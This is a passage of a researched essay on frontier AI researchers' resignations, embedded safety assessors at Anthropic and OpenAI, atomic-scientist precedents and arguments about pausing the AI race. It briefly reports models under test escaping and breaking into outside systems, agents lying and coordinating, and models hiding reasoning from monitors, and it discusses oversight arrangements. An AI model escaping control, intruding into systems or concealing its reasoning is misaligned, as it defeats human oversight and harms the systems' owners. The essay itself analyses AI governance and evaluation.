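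By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring safety measures of frontier AI companies. That is weak evidence against resigning in particular, because Congress had not responded to anyone else either. Gioino traces failed AI bills back to 2017. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency, and Congress did not create one. Later that year the Senate's leader held nine private forums with 108 participants, 44 of them from industry, and no bill followed.

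### The resignation and the incidents

Coxon resigned at the end of a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had escaped and broken into real outside systems. People credit Coxon with some things the incidents had already started. Both companies had paused some of their testing before he resigned, and more than a thousand AI company employees had already signed the July request for ways to slow down.

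Other events followed the resignation but seem to owe more to the incidents. The UN Security Council held a meeting on them around the end of September. In October some 400 scientists signed a letter asking for AI breaches to be made public. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, links the letter to the same break-ins. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found deep learning with Hinton, explained the incidents to a general audience in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* three days after Coxon's posts, and remarked that people had already written a lot about them.

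The effects of the resignation are clearest where people named it as their reason. Benton had planned to write about leaving Anthropic later, but Coxon's posts made him do it that week. Hubinger, Marks and Sanders were replying directly to Coxon, although Sanders had already been drafting a pause bill. It is less clear whether the resignation prompted Amodei's essay. The essay opened with two of Coxon's concerns, AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face, but four days is a short time to prepare such an essay, and he may have started it earlier.

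The case for a larger effect rests on OpenAI's behaviour. On 28 August, after the incidents, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. On 25 September it paused the training of its most capable models. The incidents had not stopped it in August, so something else probably changed in those four weeks. The resignation and Amodei's essay are two possible causes. A third is that OpenAI learned something worrying from its own models, since three days after the pause it cited safety concerns as its reason for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

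Coxon's posts might have had no more effect than Sharma's letter if the break-ins had not happened. The incidents would still have led to some pauses without Coxon, but perhaps to fewer public admissions by current staff.

One viral case is weak evidence about how the next resignation will go. Coxon is the obvious example because his posts spread, and the researchers whose warnings went nowhere are easy to forget. If success means a federal safety law, none of the eight resignations has succeeded, though Coxon's and Robinson's are recent. If each had a 1% chance of success, all eight would fail 92% of the time. If each had a 30% chance, all eight would still fail about 6% of the time. The record therefore rules out only very high values of s. A researcher who resigns next year also can't arrange for a recent disaster or be sure that colleagues will speak up within hours.

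### Bengio's appeal

A month after Coxon's posts, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, many of whom he had trained. He began by saying that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless, and that he stopped only when ChatGPT came out.

He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he said he was not judging those who do. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must build such AI before China, or one company before another, because he thought none of them was ready to build it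 safely. He did not expect enough regulation in time either. He quoted Coxon on former colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and so kept their heads down and tried to make their own work safe.

Bengio also had jobs to offer. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

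Clark's article suggests another reason to leave. Erica Newland, a junior lawyer at the Justice Department, stayed under Trump to make his orders less harmful. Her job was to adjust them until they were lawful, and she worked on matters targeting noncitizens. She later concluded that the department's lawyers had made the ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries easier for courts to accept by narrowing it. A safety researcher who fixes a model's worst behaviour just before release may be doing something similar. The comparison is weaker for research that could still work on much more powerful models.

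Coxon's case is the best objection to the appeal. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what he said because they were still at Anthropic, and their word counted for more because they had something to lose. If every worried researcher had left a year earlier, the company could have dismissed him as an outlier. The appeal also treats safety and capability researchers alike, although the argument from replaceability justifies staying much better for safety researchers.

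Money also limits how many people Bengio can hire. If each recruit needed $500,000 a year in pay and computing, which is low for this field, $200 million would support 100 people for four years, or the 1,171 original signatories of the July statement for about four months. Bengio said he had a plan to raise billions more, but until he does, most people who follow his advice will have to find work elsewhere. He is also recruiting for his own organisation, though he says so openly. His letter is most persuasive to capability researchers who already think the race is reckless, since they cannot say that their work makes it safer.

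### How public resignations go wrong

Some resignation letters are too vague to act on. When Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and the pressure to set aside what matters most, but a reader could not tell from it what Anthropic had done wrong or what it should do instead. Tech Brew complained of employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible", and he may not have wanted to campaign, which nobody is obliged to do.

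Coxon's charge was clear, but he wrote only that the danger might call for measures such as a temporary ban, without saying who should impose it or when. Amodei could therefore agree with him and go on training models. If Coxon had asked Anthropic to train nothing more capable than its current model until an outside evaluator approved its containment, Amodei would have had to accept or refuse. Richardson and Sassoon did not have this problem, because each was refusing a particular order. Clark cites the legal writer Benjamin Wittes, who argued in 2016 that resigning over a specific abuse moves the public more than leaving in anticipation of one.

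Being specific has legal risks, since the most convincing details are often confidential. OpenAI no longer holds departing staff to a promise not to criticise it, but companies can still sue over leaked trade secrets. American law protects someone who reports a suspected crime in confidence to a lawyer or an official, but that protection doesn't cover a post on X. Coxon mostly avoided the problem by describing incidents that the companies had already disclosed and the attitudes of his colleagues. But this approach means the public may never hear the strongest evidence. When Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938, he condemned the prime minister's policy but kept silent about the event that had prompted him to go, the rejection of a secret offer from President Roosevelt.

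The intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment found a better way to handle secrets. According to Clark, he consulted an outside lawyer, wrote a seven-page summary of the facts and put the most sensitive material in a separate two-page appendix. He then submitted the complaint through an official channel that would bring it to Congress. He didn't resign, but a researcher could prepare two similar documents before leaving, one for the public and one for an official authorized to read it.

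A resignation can also drop out of the news within a day. Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week of February 2026 that two co-founders left Elon Musk's company xAI, and much of the press treated the four departures as a single story about turnover. The co-founders had posted friendly farewells, which let Musk suggest that he had pushed them out. A resigner who wants attention for longer than a week needs to do something more, such as give evidence to a committee. The new Democratic majorities may provide opportunities for this, as several of their members have promised to investigate AI companies. Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 has not led to a law, but he was still campaigning in October 2026, when he signed the scientists' letter.

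## Working on safety from outside after leaving

Hinton can keep campaigning because reporters will keep asking for his opinion. Most people who leave an AI company are not famous, and once the press loses interest, their influence depends on what they do next.

Leavers keep their skills, contacts and reputation, and they can speak without a communications department's permission, although they still cannot reveal trade secrets. They lose the company's computing power, their place in the meetings where managers make decisions and, most seriously, their view of what is happening inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models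 that only the company's staff use, and these dangers depend on how well the company monitors those models, which outsiders cannot see.

A leaver's knowledge of the models goes out of date fastest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On the central estimate, someone who left in October 2025 missed about two years of progress at the earlier pace in a single year. Knowledge of how a company makes decisions, such as who can stop a launch, probably stays useful until the next big reorganisation. General expertise lasts longest, as the career of one physicist who left the atomic bomb project shows.

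### The atomic scientists

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, in early 1944. He had justified the work to himself as a way to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this memory four decades later and nobody else confirmed it, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

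Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb. Security officials suspected him of wanting to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They were told that he was worried about his wife in occupied Poland, so his departure gave those who might have shared his doubts no reason to voice them.

Rotblat's influence came ten years later, after he had moved into medical physics. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. Without needing any secrets, Rotblat worked out from Japanese measurements that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which made it far dirtier than the public had understood. In 1955 he helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell launch a manifesto against nuclear war that Einstein had signed, and in 1957 he helped organise a private meeting of 22 scientists from both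 sides of the Cold War in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences continued for decades, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

James Franck and Leo Szilard stayed in the project and argued. Franck, a Nobel laureate, had joined its Chicago laboratory on condition that he could give senior officials his views before the United States used a bomb. He did so in June 1945 with a report by a committee of seven. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, because it believed a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. Within days four senior physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb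 unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Groves held the petition back until 1 August, when Truman was in Germany, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

Historians still argue about how seriously Truman considered any alternative, but few think the petition could have changed his mind so late. The Chicago scientists had more effect after the war. Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) describes how they lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian commission instead. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had worked on Franck's report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and then helped to start Pugwash. People who met through the failed effort inside the project later worked together outside it.

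Hans Bethe stayed close to the government for much longer. He led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and later helped with the hydrogen bomb, although he had opposed building it. In 1958 he chaired a panel for President Eisenhower on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. The panel thought monitoring stations and inspections could detect all but small ones. That made it easier for Eisenhower to begin the technical talks that led, after many setbacks, to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bethe had wanted to ban underground tests too, but the two governments could not agree on inspections, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

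Historians differ on who deserves credit for the treaty. Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) emphasises advisers such as Bethe, who helped the president answer scientists who opposed a ban. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, emphasises public anger about fallout, to which Rotblat's calculation had contributed. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that contacts such as Pugwash changed Soviet policy, because the state was so centralised that scientists only had to convince its leader. In 1962, for example, scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept some that December. Sceptics can point out that the 1963 treaty didn't use them, and that both leaders wanted an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis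 anyway.

Pugwash also depended on people who had not left. Jerome Wiesner attended its 1960 meeting in Moscow shortly before he became President Kennedy's science adviser. Rotblat could bring such people together but could not have carried out Bethe's study, which needed classified data. Advisers, though, keep their influence only while the government wants them. Nixon abolished the president's science committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed projects he supported.

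The comparison with AI researchers is weakest on timing. Rotblat waited more than ten years for his first large success, and the treaty came eight years after that. A researcher who expects a catastrophe by 2030 needs outside work that produces results much sooner.

### Where AI researchers have gone

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. He thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace would be a win, and that researchers could build the technical means to do it. He thought the missing pieces were political will and legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together. He doubted that the will would appear while outsiders couldn't see what the companies were doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. By joining METR, he hoped to show that independent checks are possible. He also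 wanted companies to report near misses and disclose how fast their models were improving.

METR grew out of earlier departures. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, led by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, became METR. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and is now large enough to hire experienced people. It also disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies will cite such incidents when they decide how much to share with METR.

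Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit terms, went into forecasting. In April 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people. It reached people a researcher's memo would not have, including Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it. When METR estimated how fast Anthropic was moving, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the pace was several months ahead of the scenario. Forecasting may be the job least affected by losing inside information, since Kokotajlo had already written a detailed forecast in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. But outside forecasters need someone to publish figures they can check their forecasts against, and here the figures came from METR staff working inside Anthropic.

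Bengio's LawZero aims instead to build a different kind of AI. Its main idea is a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The system could check the actions an AI agent proposes and block those it rates too risky. Bengio stresses that LawZero answers to no shareholders. Funding from Canada and Germany frees it from the pressure to ship products, but makes it depend on governments whose priorities can change after an election. LawZero also needs far more computing power than METR. Even a design that works won't make anyone safer unless companies adopt it or the law requires them to. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI hoping to build AI more safely, so a recruit should ask what would stop LawZero from joining the race if its money ran short.

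Government institutes offer a more direct route to ministers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it tests models before release. Christiano joined the American institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety. The next year a new administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name and shifted its focus to standards and national security. Both institutes began without legal power to demand access to models, so they have needed the companies' cooperation, much as METR does.

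### Assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, people who have left an AI company have been able to return as embedded assessors, who work inside the company for an outside organisation that publishes the findings. Amodei and Altman both promised such assessors "employee-like access" in September, but their companies then agreed quite different terms.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work at the company. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

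| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Laptops, offices and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
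| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, the assessors must first tell OpenAI | Not covered in the published terms |
| **What the company can remove** | Agreed categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
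| **What the assessors can say about limits** | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | What they asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the group cannot publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally, which is a large gap if those are the most dangerous ones. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends. In return, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there.

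Apollo Research agreed to publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule will probably matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that monitoring was switched off during part of a training run. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it another way, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

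Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a contractor, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and it can set its own priorities within that run.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's obligations under the White House accord but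 fell short of Altman's pledge. He was still glad of it, since nobody had forced OpenAI to act. His judgement seems right, provided the pilots lead to broader access in 2027, as Transluce says it and OpenAI intend.

### Voice or capture

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these staff from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Bank examiners, by contrast, get their authority from the law.

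Bank examiners have sometimes failed even with the law behind them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its staff had missed so much. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised, and one employee told him that capture had set in within weeks. So Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is less reassuring than it was presumably meant to be.

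The most direct evidence about METR's independence comes from its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR disclosed that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. It also wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stood by its conclusions, and a captured evaluator would be unlikely to disclose all this, but METR was clearly under pressure.

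METR's November work at Anthropic is better evidence of independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed led to calls for new regulation, and few companies would have chosen to publish either finding.

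However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could have helped other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants a slower race. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the agreed categories it announced in October. The work began in August, probably under older terms, so METR's next report should show whether the new ones make a difference. Until then, readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, so METR staff's friendships inside Anthropic matter more.

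Money can also tie a leaver to a former employer. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. A leaver who still holds shares in a former employer would break the rule on shares, and should sell them or give them away before assessing that company.

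On this evidence, METR's position at Anthropic is a form of voice, though capture is a serious risk. The OpenAI arrangements are too new to judge, and Transluce's is the easiest for the company to control. Someone who leaves a company and becomes an outside assessor regains much of the current information they lost by leaving, but gives up part of their new freedom to speak. Coxon could say whatever he believed about his colleagues, while an assessor who hears the same things inside OpenAI may have to wait for the company to confirm them before repeating them.

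An assessor's best protection is probably the threat to leave and say why. In the early-2026 exercise, companies could withdraw silently, so a break with an assessor would have gone unnoticed. Amodei and Altman have now both publicly promised embedded assessors, so METR's departure would embarrass either of them. The threat is weaker at OpenAI, which would still have three other assessors if one left. The four could strengthen it by agreeing beforehand which refusals would make them all leave, such as denying access to the records of a serious incident.

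## Whether a safety-minded company should stay at the frontier

One reason for a careful company to stay at the frontier is that outside assessors need a developer of powerful models that will give them access. Some dangers, such as a model hiding its reasoning from its monitors, appear only in the strongest models, and the company that has those models can study the dangers first. Rivals sometimes copy a successful company's safety practices. Governments also have reason to believe a leading company's warnings, because the company would lose money if governments acted on them.

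A lead can also let a company be more cautious. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can monitor more heavily, or delay when a training run looks risky, only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker is less alarmed than most people in this dispute and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. An AI start-up sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect the views in it.

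In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development takes better safety methods, better ways to measure risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to slow down when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. A company at the frontier is well placed to improve the methods and the measurements. Restraint fits the argument for staying less well, because slowing down is harder for a company when everything it gains by staying depends on not falling far behind.

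### What Anthropic changed

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* report. Amodei has since defended building ever stronger models as a "race to the top", in which the leading developers' safety advances spread to everyone else.

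Some safety practices have spread between companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to go past set levels of danger until it had matching safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the evaluators who became METR had helped develop the idea and were urging other companies to adopt it. Anthropic's influence is clearer on embedded assessors, where Altman matched Amodei's promise the day Amodei made it, although OpenAI's terms turned out narrower. CA23 (2026), a severe critic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy.

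The policies Anthropic seeks with that influence are more debatable. A draft AI bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He thinks a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough.

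Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, sets a stricter test. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that a company that builds superintelligence because it cannot stop the race has a duty to do everything in its power to change the race. He complains that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon had really been criticising Anthropic. The test seems fair for any company that stays in order to be heard. Amodei has said more in his essays than most of his rivals have, but far more people watch television than read long essays on AI policy.

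### What Anthropic added to the race

Anthropic finished training its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic became less cautious. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Competition also weakened its safety policies. Anthropic decided to end "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record of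 what some business customers do with its models, but then reversed the decision. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. The version of its scaling policy that it adopted in February 2026 promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful alignment research, good precedents on transparency, and real sacrifices in 2026. But he thinks it has also advanced the frontier, helped Chinese developers who train their models on the output of American models, and pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He finds the company's overall effect hard to justify.

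How much Anthropic speeds up AI development is a judgement, because nobody can observe the world without it. OpenAI and Google would still have competed with each other. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers and many of its researchers would move to its rivals, so progress would slow by much less than Anthropic's share of the work. But the pressure of a third strong competitor would be gone, and OpenAI and Google might then find it easier to agree on a slower pace. If they are as reckless as Anthropic's leaders have feared, though, they might not want to.

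Anthropic's opinion of its rivals is therefore central, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a motive to judge them too harshly. It justifies pushing the frontier by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so the more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. That is especially uncomfortable for people who see themselves as altruists. Zarkesh says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

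The letter also cites a recent example, OpenAI's publication of its models' "perplexity losses", which measure how badly a model predicts text and are among the industry's most closely guarded numbers. Zarkesh saw this as an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. According to IT之家, he complained that Amodei's latest essay gave the disclosure a single sentence, and wished that Amodei and Altman would spend more time talking. His argument about incentives could also apply to someone who has left, since he has his own decision to justify. It is still a good reason for Anthropic to have people outside the company check its view of OpenAI.

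### Refusing one customer

A company can stay at the frontier without serving everyone. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop them.

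The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

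Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of powerful AI, because rival companies agreed to supply it. But the refusal may have affected the terms of their contracts. OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to its contract after public criticism, and Google's contract included non-binding limits on the two uses that Anthropic had refused. If Anthropic had not refused publicly, few people would have known to ask OpenAI and Google about those uses.

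Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and gave up the Pentagon's business in the same week. Losing a $200 million contract hurt the company, and the supply-chain label could have hurt it much more, but neither required it to train weaker models. Zarkesh writes that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed very high, and the Pentagon case is consistent with that. It shows that Anthropic will give up money and favour for a principle, but not whether it would give up its lead.

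### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Some people think the careful companies should give up their lead now. On 31 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argued against it in *Against SURA*. According to Alexander (2026), it requires companies that take the danger seriously to stop even if they expect the others to race on, their worried employees to quit whether they work on capabilities or safety, and worried countries to restrict AI even if rivals such as China don't.

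Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. People would use the time to solve alignment or to make the pause permanent. Plan C is for a world where nobody can get a global pause in time. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allowed. They would study alignment with the help of nearly superintelligent AI, then release a system they hoped was safe just before the careless company caught up. Alexander calls this dangerous but can't think of much that would be better in that situation.

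The disagreement is about how SURA affects Plan C. If the careful companies stop and their safety staff leave, the companies at the front when superintelligence is near will not want to pause, and they will lack good people to make use of a pause. Alexander thinks SURA's supporters are giving up Plan C for a tiny improvement in the chance of Plan A, or for none. He adds that before 2023 most people in AI safety thought Plan A was hopeless and prepared for Plan C, and that newcomers often do not know anyone took Plan C seriously.

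The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days later in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He accepts that a global pause may fail and that the world should prepare for this, which he calls Alexander's best point. But he denies that every person and company must therefore prepare for both outcomes, since some can work on the pause while others work on the fallback. Plan C would suffer if every careful company stopped, but one more resignation or paused company might help both plans, because slower progress gives alignment research more time. Mowshowitz also thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously get results. Coxon's resignation has so far brought attention but no law, so it supports this last claim only if attention counts as a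 result.

### Buterin, Pace and Alexander's reply

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that it amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for racing. In both, powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good side, so we should get there first. Buterin applies a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays, between methods that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, and methods that serve right and wrong equally well, such as violence. Racing is the second kind, because a company that wrongly believes itself careful will race just as hard as one that really is careful. Buterin prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them.

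If every company that trusted itself followed Plan C, all of them would race until the last moment, whereas if everyone followed SURA the danger would stop. Alexander's difficulty with this is that not everyone will follow SURA. In a reply on X he repeated that he would first choose a pause by everyone and next a pause among the careful companies, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree one. But if bargaining fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. He gave four comparisons:

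- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out so that Republicans win.
- He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together, but would not ask one to disarm alone.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

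*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) answered with comparisons in which the better side builds the same dangerous thing as its rival. In one, a Mexican drug cartel arms itself to overthrow the government, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country that wants to seize power stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to end all human life, and a second country does the same to stop it. In a third, a social network kills its users, and a rival builds an equally deadly one that it plans to make safe once everyone has joined. In the last, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

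The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine can win its war without destroying Europe, but a careful company that wins the race may still cause the catastrophe. Alexander's comparisons are therefore better if careful companies would build a much safer superintelligence, and Pace's are better if nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. Three of Pace's examples also put the reader in the position of a government that could stop both sides or a user who can avoid both products, but a company cannot force its rivals to stop. Only the doomsday device example resembles the position of an employee deciding whether to stay.

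### When two companies choose

A table shows why the companies' opinions of each other matter so much. Suppose a careful company and one rival each decide whether to pause or race, and each rates the outcomes from 0 to 10 by its own values. The ratings are invented.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company pauses** | Careful 8, rival 8 | Careful 1, rival 9 |
| **Careful company races** | Careful 6, rival 1 | Careful 3, rival 3 |

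The careful company fears catastrophe more than it wants to win, so it would rather pause with its rival, worth 8, than race alone, worth 6. The rival prefers to race whatever the careful company does, because it gets 9 instead of 8 if the careful company pauses and 3 instead of 1 if the careful company races. The careful company knows this and races too, since racing gives it 3 and pausing alone would give it 1. Each ends up with 3, although both would have preferred the 8 from pausing together.

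Now suppose the rival comes to fear catastrophe as much as the careful company does, and so also rates racing ahead alone at 6. Each company then does best by copying the other. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 8p + (1 − p) to the careful company and racing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. A careful company that wrongly puts p at 30% will race against a rival that was willing to pause. This is Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic and OpenAI.

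Inspection can help even if the rival still rates racing alone at 9. Suppose both agree to pause, inspectors would catch a cheat with probability d, and the careful company would then resume. Cheating is worth 9(1 − d) + 3d, or 9 − 6d, to the rival, and keeping the agreement is worth 8, so a one-in-five chance of being caught would deter it. This assumes the careful company loses nothing before it resumes. If the rival could train in secret for months first, the inspectors would have to be much better.

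### When the leader is six months ahead

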